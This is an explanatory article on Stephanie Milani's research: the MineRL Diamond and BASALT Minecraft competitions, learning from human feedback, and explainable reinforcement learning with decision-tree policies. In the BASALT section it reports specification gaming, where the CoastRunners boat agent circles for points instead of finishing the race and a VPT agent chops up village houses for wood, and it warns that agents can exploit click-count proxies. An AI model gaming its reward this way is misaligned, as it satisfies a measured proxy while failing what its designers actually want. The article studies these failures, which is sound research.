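# Stephanie Milani on learning from human feedback and explainable reinforcement learning

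## Milani's career and stated views, and the MineRL Diamond competitions

Stephanie Milani is a machine-learning researcher who works on agents, programs that take a series of actions to reach a goal. She studies how agents can learn tasks that nobody can write down as a formula, how people can judge the results, and how to make agents' decisions understandable. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and then joined New York University. Between 2019 and 2022, she helped run the MineRL competitions, in which teams trained agents to play the video game Minecraft.

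### Learning to chop a tree

A Minecraft player starts in a world of blocks with no items and must chop a tree for a log before making almost anything. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to chop a tree.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's actions. Here, the agent gets 1 point when a log enters its inventory and nothing otherwise. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, such as continuing to hit a tree trunk in front of it. The policy starts out close to random, but an agent using an ordinary mouse and keyboard must attack a tree 60 times in a row to get a log, even if it is already facing the tree. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the odds of a random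 policy doing this at one in 2^60, or roughly one in a quintillion. An agent that never gets a log receives no reward to learn from.

A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and which actions they took while doing a task. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the person's action from what they saw. It needs no reward function, but small errors can lead the agent into situations that no recording covers. Learning from human feedback is a broader term for training on any information people give about what they want, including demonstrations and comparisons, in place of a programmed reward. In a comparison, someone might watch two agents gather wood, one in the forest and one from the wall of a villager's house, and say which did better, whereas the reward function above would give both agents 1 point.

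### Career

Milani (2024) lists in her CV two bachelor's degrees from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in computer science and psychology, both from 2019. That year she also co-wrote a paper on how people in different cultures perceive the behaviour of household robots, so her interest in how people judge machines dates back to at least 2019. She went straight on to a PhD at Carnegie Mellon under Fei Fang and interned twice at Microsoft Research, with Katja Hofmann in Cambridge in 2021 and with Geoffrey Gordon in Montreal in 2022. In 2024 she joined working groups of the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

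At NYU, Milani became an assistant professor and faculty fellow at the Courant Institute. She announced on her website that she would move to Johns Hopkins University in 2026 as an assistant professor of computer science. She has also continued to organise competitions. The PokéAgent Challenge website lists her on the organising team for the contest, which was part of the NeurIPS 2025 conference and was for agents that play Pokémon.

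### Her statements on AI risk

Milani's most direct statement on AI risk is *Stephanie Milani*, a short profile she wrote while at Carnegie Mellon for the Future of Life Institute's community of existential safety researchers. She argues that AI systems are hard to align with human values because those values are "complex, diverse, and often conflicting". She thinks pre-defined reward functions can produce misaligned behaviour as environments grow more complex, and that learning directly from demonstrations and feedback is a way around this. Her example is BASALT, the later MineRL contest on tasks without a reward function. She also calls interpretability, which she describes as understanding and auditing how a system decides, a critical part of existential safety, but mentions her own work on it only in a closing line that begins "Separately". The profile is more a statement of motives than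 an argument, and she does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much either line of work would reduce the risk.

She framed the same research differently for a university audience. In the abstract of her 2026 talk at NYU Courant's *CILVR Seminar*, "Rethinking AI Agents: Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning", she asks how to build agents that can support decisions in healthcare or shape the education of millions of students. She does not mention existential risk. This time she puts interpretability first, describing algorithms for learning transparent policies. She follows this with a mental-health project, in which human-centred design supplies the agent's objectives, and then the benchmark for learning from human feedback, which she motivates by noting that complex human domains "often defy precise specification". The two audiences probably explain most of the difference. In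 both texts, she worries about objectives that somebody has to write down in advance.

### The diamond task

The early MineRL contests did have a precise written objective, which was for the agent to obtain a diamond. In Minecraft, this takes a long chain of crafting. The player turns logs into planks, uses the planks to make sticks and a crafting table, and then makes a wooden pickaxe at the table. With that pickaxe the player can dig stone, which is used to make a furnace and a better pickaxe that can mine iron ore. The player smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace and uses them to make the iron pickaxe needed to dig out a diamond. The organisers attached a reward to each item, given once per game, and the last column adds up these rewards.

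| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explain in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that they chose the steep rise to favour agents that get close to a diamond over agents that collect the easy items very reliably. A team's score was its agent's average total over 100 or 200 games, so an agent that reached the stone pickaxe every time and then stopped would score 99. The agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it was carrying, and in 2021 it had 15 minutes of game time.

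An RL agent might well have obtained a diamond with enough practice, but the organisers did not want to reward whoever could afford the most practice. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) wrote that leading RL systems needed exponentially more samples (frames of play), which restricted their development to "a continually shrinking segment of the AI community". The organisers therefore capped training at 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play, on modest fixed hardware. They also gave every team a dataset of more than 60 million frames of people playing, each paired with the action the person took, and hoped that these demonstrations could replace most of the trial and error.

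The rules barred hand-written behaviour, because teams could otherwise get around the cap on practice by programming the answer. For instance, a team could not program an agent to switch to a new sub-policy once it had collected a set number of logs. In the final round, teams submitted training code instead of a trained agent, and the organisers ran it from scratch in an altered version of the game.

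### Three years of results

The 2019 contest drew over 1,000 registrations and 662 submissions, but nobody found a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning team had an average score of 61.61 and came within a couple of items of the goal in its best games. The top four teams all used hierarchical RL, in which one policy chooses among several others that each handle a part of the task. The runner-up scored 42.41 after training only on the human recordings, while a team that used RL with no human data came ninth with 7.87. Teams differ in skill as well as in method, so this is weak evidence that human data helps, as the organisers had hoped.

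The rules worked less well. A committee had to read the code by hand to find forbidden tricks, which took more hours than planned. The review still left in one kind of domain knowledge, since all nine top teams had shortened the list of possible actions, for example by removing those that human experts almost never used.

In 2020 the organisers answered by scrambling the controls. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe a pair of neural networks: an encoder g that turns an ordinary action, such as crafting planks, into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a decoder f that turns any such list back into an action. They trained the pair to minimise

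L = E[d(f(g(y)), y) + h(g(y), Z)] + E[h(f(z), X)]

Here y is a random action from the ordinary set X, and z is a random point in the box Z of permitted lists. The function d measures how far the decoded action is from the original, and h is zero inside a given set and grows outside it. Minimising d keeps every real action reachable. The two h terms keep encoded actions in the box and ensure that any point in the box decodes to a valid game action. Teams worked only with the 64 numbers, which had no readable meaning. The organisers encoded the inventory the same way but did not encode the screen image.

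Teams adapted quickly. Many used k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting points into groups, to reduce the scrambled actions in the human recordings to about 100 typical ones, from which the agent chose. This worked, but one team noticed that using too few clusters left out some rare, essential actions. Again, no agent obtained a diamond. The winner scored 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, which left 39.55 as the best score. The average final-round score of the top nine fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42, even with the disqualified entry included.

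For 2021 the organisers kept the strict contest as a "research" track and added an "intro" track where almost anything was allowed, hand-coding and unlimited training included. They wanted to attract newcomers. They also got a natural experiment, since some teams entered both:

| Team | Research track (final round) | Intro track |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 76.97 | 442.38 |
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | 645.55 |

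Agents in the intro track found the contest's first diamonds. WinOrGoHome's agent found one in 21 of 100 games. It learned by RL, choosing among 20 actions the team had designed by hand, with a more elaborate reward scheme and about 2.5 billion frames of play, roughly 300 times the research track's limit. That result alone does not show how much came from the team's knowledge and how much from the extra practice. X3's entry is clearer evidence of the effect of knowledge. The team wrote nearly the whole routine by hand and used learning only for chopping trees, and its agent still found a diamond in 10% of games.

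Kanervisto and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are good at different things. Once an agent has the materials, a single if-then statement can handle crafting. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program, and learning does it better. Crafting is difficult for a learning agent because it rarely comes up. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent must build a crafting table, put it down, face it and choose one particular action, and it needs to do this only once per game. Under the cap on frames, an agent had about 450 full-length games in which to discover this sequence. The research-track agents' performance dropped sharply at the wooden pickaxe, while the best intro-track agent's did not. Kanervisto and colleagues also concede that the cap may have been too strict, and that Minecraft ran at no more than 300 frames a second, which slowed down testing of variations.

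Under the strict terms, the best score rose from 61.61 to 76.97 over three years of work. The 2021 rules were harder, so these scores somewhat understate the progress, but the average was still lower than an agent would score by making a stone pickaxe in every game.

### Diamonds since 2021

The first big advance after the contests came from dropping their limits. In June 2022 Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published VPT, short for Video PreTraining. There is a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but it does not record which keys the player pressed. The team paid contractors to play while it logged their inputs, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The team then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained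 a general Minecraft policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

The policy trained only by cloning made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A policy trained only by RL, from a random start, received almost no reward. The successful version went through cloning on all the video, further cloning on videos of early play, and then RL with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. During RL, a penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one, because otherwise it lost skills such as smelting before it had a chance to use them. This version found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 15% and 12% for human players with the same goal.

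WinOrGoHome had already reached a similar rate, 21%, a year earlier, but that agent had 15 minutes and a hand-made set of actions. VPT used the mouse and keyboard as a person would, even dragging items across the crafting menu. Its training took 720 GPUs for nine days of cloning and then around 14 billion frames of RL, some 1,750 times the MineRL allowance.

DreamerV3, released as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, needed no human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) had the agent learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, and then improve its policy on imagined sequences of play. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million frames, in nine days on one GPU. This result counts training runs in which a diamond turned up at some point, while VPT's 20% counts individual games,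 so the two figures are not comparable. DreamerV3 also played with easier block breaking, which removes much of the difficulty of hitting a tree 60 times in a row. Even so, 100 million frames is only about 12 times the MineRL cap, and the result weakens the contests' assumption that an agent on a small budget would need human examples.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, instead learns the diamond task only from a fixed set of recordings and never plays the real game during training (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The motive is robotics, where running a partly trained policy in the physical world is often unsafe.

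VPT and DreamerV3 both learned from points for items, which leave a good deal out. Karolis Ramanauskas, a co-organiser of the 2021 contest, was experimenting with VPT when he saw it walk into a village and start chopping up a house. He told Science News Explores, in *How to design artificial intelligence that acts nice*, that a beam in a wall looks just like a tree to the agent. Its rewards for gathering wood had probably made the habit stronger. In the same 2024 article, Milani says the judges of the 2022 BASALT contest, where teams started from VPT, looked at whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided doing harm along the way. She said the point was also "how you want an agent to do it".

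## BASALT: Minecraft tasks with no reward function, judged by people

In 2021 the MineRL organisers added BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a contest with no reward function. Teams received a description of each task in English, and people watched videos of the agents and judged which did better. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, led the first contest because he was frustrated by the lack of good benchmarks for methods that learn from people's preferences. Milani helped organise it and was first author of both the retrospective on the 2022 contest and the paper on its dataset.

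### Why leave out the reward?

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue that a reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants, and often flawed evidence. RL, however, treats it as the full definition of what an agent should do. Their example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but their agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*.

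This is specification gaming, where an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to the points for intermediate steps, which made circling a better policy than racing. The Diamond contests also rewarded intermediate steps, but only once per item per game, so an agent could not collect the same reward repeatedly within a game.

The organisers also criticised how researchers test methods that learn from human feedback. Researchers often use ordinary RL benchmarks, hiding the reward from the agent and measuring how much of it the agent collects. But the environment can steer an agent towards the goal without any feedback. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven purely by curiosity tends to score well without ever seeing a reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that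 received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because agents that survive longer tend to score more. Minecraft steers agents less, since a player can survive for hours without building a house.

Shah, Wild and colleagues also hoped that better methods would help with regulation. Nobody knows how to define "fair" or "safe" in code, but a law could require companies to train a system to match what a reasonable person means by those words. They conceded that people disagree about such judgments and that the training would match only a particular person's view.

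### The four tasks

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down from the surface, and end the game once inside | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then end the game facing it, as if taking a scenic picture | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
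| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then look around to show it off | 12 minutes |

These are fuzzy tasks, which people can describe and judge but cannot easily define in code. A program could check whether a pen holds two chickens, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether something is "beautiful", or whether a house differs slightly from its neighbours but keeps their style, as the organisers wanted.

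Demonstrations help, but an agent that only copies them can miss essential steps. The organisers gave teams a behavioural-cloning agent as a starting point. On the waterfall task, it learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but seldom made one. Shah, Wild and colleagues suspect this was because pouring the water is a tiny fraction of the actions in a recording.

### From videos to a score

The organisers record every agent in the same fixed set of test worlds. A judge watches two agents attempt the same task in the same world, then picks the better one or calls a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system, uses many of these comparisons to estimate each agent's skill on that task. Unlike Elo, the chess rating system, it also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps the organisers choose the most informative pair to show next.

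To combine the tasks, they convert each agent's rating x on a task into a normalised score:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the mean of all the agents' ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. An agent's final result is its average score over the four tasks.

The floor of 1 matters when agents are nearly equal. Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 at building houses, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 30, 25 and 20 at finding caves, with a standard deviation of 5. Without the floor, their scores would be −1, 0 and +1 for houses and +1, 0 and −1 for caves. All three would tie on average, even though A is far better at caves and C is only slightly better at houses. With the floor, dividing by 1 instead of 0.1 shrinks the house scores to −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the averages become 0.45, 0 and −0.45. TrueSkill's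 uncertainty about a single agent in 2021 was typically around 0.7, so a difference of 0.1 is almost certainly noise.

### The 2021 contest

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give these scores for the top four and the cloning baseline:

| Team | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
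|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 2.81 | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| mina | 0.05 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

KAIROS won almost entirely because of its results on the waterfall task. Its agent followed a state machine, a hand-made plan that moves from one subtask to the next. The team labelled about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise things such as caves, mountains and animals. It also trained a policy on the human recordings to walk to a good spot. Experts scripted most of the rest. In the cave task, for instance, the agent ended the game whenever the network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

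The obsidian team trained its agent entirely on the demonstrations. The team's method, IQ-Learn, infers from them how valuable each action is in each situation, which gives the agent both a policy and an implied reward. The team also gave the agent a memory of earlier frames, which helped it stay near a new waterfall and end the game, whereas an agent without memory might wander off.

NotYourRL tried to learn a reward model, a network that predicts how good a clip of play is, from comparisons between clips. The team ran out of time to ask people, so it generated the comparisons with rules that ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip over 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, and the team submitted a version trained only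 by imitation. The team attributed the failure to good and bad clips being easy to tell apart without knowing much about the task. A network could get many of these comparisons right by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good animal pen. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the automatic labels than against human preferences, which the team never tested.

The choice of floor determined the winner. The house ratings of all ten teams and the baseline fell within 0.3 points of each other, and without a floor those gaps would have counted as much as the large gaps in the waterfall ratings. Recalculating from the published scores without the floor puts obsidian first and KAIROS fourth.

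### The 2022 contest

For the second contest, teams could start from VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model, so their agents could already walk around and explore. The organisers also added two expert human players and an agent that pressed buttons at random. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the results, of which these are a selection:

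| Player | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
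| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

GoUp scored 1.05 points above the cloning baseline but 1.44 points below the weaker human. The team noticed that each task involves walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. It fine-tuned VPT for the walking and trained image detectors on more than 25,000 labelled images to find the targets. For the last step it mostly wrote scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and door.

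UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations became too different.

### Did the contests reward learning from people?

The organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, which they defined broadly enough to include labelled images and demonstrations. Both years' winners did some learning from such feedback, but KAIROS and GoUp also depended on people writing down how to do the task, which the contest was meant to make unnecessary. In 2021, the organisers had set aside up to ten hours of live human feedback for retraining each leading entry, but none of the top teams used any.

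KAIROS returned in 2022 with an agent much closer to the original idea. It learned from demonstrations and from people's live choices between videos of its play, and it scored slightly worse than the cloning baseline. KABasalt, which also tried to learn a reward from preferences, scored a little lower still, at −0.38.

Shah, Wild and colleagues left the rules open because engineers outside a contest can build a system however they like. They banned little beyond taking extra information from inside the game. This also saved work, since the Diamond organisers had to read code to look for forbidden tricks, while Shah, Wang and colleagues had barely any questions about the rules. To reward research as well as results, the 2021 organisers gave a creativity prize, which went to NotYourRL. In 2022 five advisers each chose a team for a $1,000 research prize; two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt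 and one chose KAIROS. The main prizes were $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000.

I find the defence of open rules convincing as far as cheating goes.

BASALT's weakness is that its four tasks were public from the start and only the test worlds were new, which favors scripted solutions. Keeping the tasks secret until the deadline would have given general learning methods a better chance.

### What the judges noticed

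In 2023, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues released the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (*BEDD*), a large record of human play and human judgment from the 2022 contest. It has 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in all, with the key presses and mouse movements for each frame. It also has 3,049 pairwise comparisons by 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

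Each worker gave an overall verdict and a written reason, and answered specific questions, such as which player chose the better location. These answers showed weaknesses that a single score or a pass-or-fail test would have missed. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at nearly the human rate, but it chose poor sites and took poor pictures. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves but often failed to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak part.

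As of 2023, no learning agent had beaten the human players on any of the questions. The two human players had co-written the paper and were experts at the game, so they were harder to beat than average players.

### How good a measure is human comparison?

With human judges, nobody has to define a good waterfall in advance. Judges can also compare two partial failures, which is hard when each is scored on its own. Their written reasons and answers to specific questions help a team see what went wrong.

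The results are noisy, though. Only 0.12 points separated first from third place in 2021, and Shah, Wang and colleagues say a second round of judging might have reordered the top three. Judges that year called a draw 80% of the time. In 2022 the rate fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, which made each comparison more informative. Milani and colleagues had switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk, required written reasons and thrown out 417 poor answers. The agents had also improved, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new judging.

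Scores also depend on who else took part. KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 and GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 come from different groups of agents, and the 2022 group included two expert humans. These scores therefore can't be used to measure progress from one year to the next.

The 2022 judging cost $14,849, or just under $5 per valid comparison, according to *BEDD*. A new team can reuse the stored videos and verdicts, but it still has to pay people to judge its own agent. Milani and colleagues suggest cheaper measures for monitoring training, such as counting right mouse clicks to estimate roughly how many blocks an agent places, but warn that agents can easily exploit these counts if they are used as targets. An agent rewarded for clicking could click repeatedly without building a house, which is the same problem as in CoastRunners.

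A model that judges videos might be a better substitute, and *BEDD* expresses the hope that its comparisons will help train one. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *BrowserArena* (2025), a test of web-browsing agents, GPT-4o agreed with people's verdicts on 68% of 25 tasks, but on only 48% when it had just screen recordings, which are all a BASALT judge gets. In *GameAnything* (2026), an automated judge of AI-made games ranked six models in the same order as human annotators did. That judge could also playtest the games, and ranking six models is easier than getting each verdict right. Researchers still use human comparisons too. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) ranked AI website builders using more than 4,000 expert judgments and a method derived from TrueSkill.

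### Newer agents on the same tasks

The strongest recent results on BASALT come from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their agent, Mirror, uses a video model, trained on Minecraft recordings and then on the BASALT demonstrations, to generate a short clip of what should happen next. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would make it happen. It learns from scratch from five hours of the agent's own play, with no reward and no record of what human players pressed.

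| Task | Mirror | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 91% | 100% |

When the second model trained on human players' recorded actions instead, Mirror reached 91% on caves and 45% on waterfalls. With only 11 test worlds, each gain amounts to one world. Even so, an agent that learned from human videos is now close to people at finding caves and well ahead of GoUp's mix of learning and scripts. Scripts still do better on pens and houses.

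These figures are success rates under fixed rules, which Ryu and colleagues chose over human comparison for fairness. A waterfall counts if the agent pours the water and ends the game with the waterfall in view, regardless of how it looks. Mirror and GoUp tie under that rule, because it doesn't count the poor sites and poor pictures that the 2022 judges noticed.

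## The survey of explainable reinforcement learning and the decision-tree policies

The BASALT judges watched videos that showed what an agent did but not why. Explainable reinforcement learning covers methods that show people what an RL agent will do and why. Milani has co-written a survey of the field and several papers on decision-tree policies, which choose each action through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read.

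### Three kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts 49 papers into three classes by which part of the agent they explain.

*Feature importance* explanations identify what in the current situation led to an action. One method blurs a patch of the screen in an Atari game, measures how much the agent's choice changes, and repeats this across the screen. The result is a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced the decision.

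*Learning process and MDP* explanations trace an agent's behaviour to its training or to the definition of its task. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an RL task. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. One method in this class finds the recorded experiences whose removal would most change the agent's estimates of future reward.

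*Policy-level* explanations describe what the agent does over the long run. One method makes a highlight reel of the moments when a bad action would harm the agent most, leaving out near-duplicates. This helps when the stakes are high, but the reel doesn't show how those moments relate to each other.

### Splitting up a Q-value

Many of these methods use Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. In reward decomposition, a programmer divides the reward into named parts before training, and the agent learns a Q-value for each part. The parts add up to the whole:

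Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a Minecraft agent in a village needs wood. It can chop a beam out of a house or walk to the forest, and its reward has parts for wood, time and damage to the village.

| Action | Wood | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the beam | 10 | −1 | −6 | 3 |
| Walk to the forest | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |

The agent walks to the forest, which is worth 3 points more in total. Only the parts show that this is because of the damage penalty, without which the beam would win by 9 to 6. If the agent chopped up houses instead, the programmer could use the parts to see whether the damage penalty was too small.

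The programmer has to choose the parts in advance, though, so this method doesn't work on an agent that is already trained. It also needs a reward function, which BASALT's tasks did not have.

### The survey's warnings

Some researchers collect examples of people explaining their moves in a game and train a model to write similar explanations for an agent's moves. The model might write that the agent moved left to avoid a car, when the agent's network was responding to something else. Milani and colleagues call these explanations rationalisations and warn that they can increase people's trust without giving them a good reason for it.

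Other methods train a simple model to imitate a neural-network policy. The simple model may be easy to read, but the network still chooses the actions. If the two agree in 95% of states, a reader could be wrong about what the network does in the other 5%, which may include the dangerous ones. One way to avoid this is to run the simple model instead of the network, as Milani's tree papers do.

Only 12 of the 49 papers included user studies, and some of those gave an incomplete picture. Milani and colleagues stress that people may believe an explanation is useful when it isn't. They recommend a user study for every new form of explanation, to measure whether people understand it and how much mental effort it takes. They knew of only one benchmark with a principled method for human evaluation, BASALT, and it does not test explanations. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement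 Learning*, had already found that most methods mimic a complex model instead of designing a simple one, and that researchers often neglect the human side.

The journal version, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning: A Survey and Comparative Review*, which went online in ACM Computing Surveys in 2023, keeps the three classes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a separate work with the same title as the preprint, instead sorts more than 250 papers by what a method explains and how it provides the explanation. Separating the two makes it easier to distinguish a saliency map, which covers one decision, from a decision tree, which sets out the whole policy. Milani and colleagues put both in the same class. Their scheme, however, shows more clearly that a large share of the field borrowed its methods from work on classifiers, which explains single outputs, and that fewer papers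 dealt with long-term behaviour.

### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

Milani's tree methods build on VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to turn a trained neural network into a decision tree. It repeats four steps:

1. The current tree plays the game. In the first round, the network plays instead.
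2. The network labels each state reached with the action it would have taken, and the algorithm adds these examples to its dataset.
3. The algorithm draws a training set from the data, picking important states more often.
4. A standard tree-learning program fits a new tree to that training set.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The second step addresses the main weakness of behavioural cloning, because the data include situations the tree got into through its own mistakes.

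The third step uses the network's Q-values. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network expects from following its own policy and the minimum is over all available actions. Suppose there are two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9. The network takes the better one, so V(s) is 10 and the weight is 1. If the Q-values are 10 and −50, the weight is 60, and the algorithm is 60 times as likely to draw that state. A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, so it should be most accurate where a mistake is expensive.

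In Atari Pong, VIPER's weighting reduced the size of the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes (tests and final actions) to 769.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that software could verify them. In a simplified Pong, their 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 trial games, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. They added one test to the tree to correct the bad action, and the solver proved that the new version never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

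### Letting the agent build its own tree

VIPER trains a decision tree to copy a network that learned without any limit on its complexity. The tree can therefore be much worse than the network, or needlessly large because it reproduces quirks of the network's behaviour. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the task so that the agent builds a tree as it learns.

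In their version, the policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state, not the feature's actual value. The bounds start at 0 and 1. At each step the agent either takes an action in the original task or tests a feature against a threshold and receives a small penalty. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a cart, and the pole's angle is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent tests whether the angle is at most 0.5. It isn't, so the bounds become 0.5 and 1, and the agent pushes the cart to the right. The bounds then reset.

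The policy always starts from the same bounds, so it always makes the same first test, and each later choice depends only on the answers so far. The policy is therefore a decision tree. To write out the tree, a program records the network's choice at the starting bounds, follows both possible answers, and repeats this until every branch ends in a real action. The tree matches the learned policy exactly, so the network is no longer needed after training. The penalty for testing encourages the agent to keep the tree small.

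Topin and colleagues named the training procedure CUSTARD and compared it with VIPER. In a crafting task with seven items, some of which require others, both methods reached the best possible reward. The best version of CUSTARD used trees that averaged 3.9 tests deep, compared with 5.7 or 6.0 for VIPER.

Another task was a three-lane road, where one lane gives 10% less reward and the other two have potholes. CUSTARD's best version scored 49.2 out of 50 and VIPER 46.3, although CUSTARD's tree was deeper. When the researchers limited the depth so that the tree was too small to steer around the potholes, CUSTARD learned to use the lane without any, while VIPER still imitated an expert policy that weaved between lanes, and hit potholes. Because the researchers designed the road so that cutting down the best large tree would not produce the best small one, the result shows that this problem can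 occur but not how common it is.

Training an agent this way is also difficult. In *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried two versions of CUSTARD on five tiny problems of sorting 16 points into two classes. A tree two tests deep could sort every point correctly, but neither version consistently found the best tree. VIPER isn't guaranteed to find the best tree either. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

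### MAVIPER: trees for a team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to several agents. The paper's simpler algorithm, IVIPER, trains a tree for each agent separately while expert neural networks control the others. This causes problems when the whole team switches to trees, because each tree has learned to work with experts and its teammates now make different and often worse choices.

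MAVIPER trains the trees together, with three changes:

- All the trees play together to collect the data.
- The weight of a state for agent i is the gap in Q-value between the expert's action and agent i's worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. States where agent i can make a difference get more weight.
- The algorithm grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each training example, and it drops examples where too few would act correctly. A tree therefore doesn't use up its few tests on situations that its teammates will get wrong anyway.

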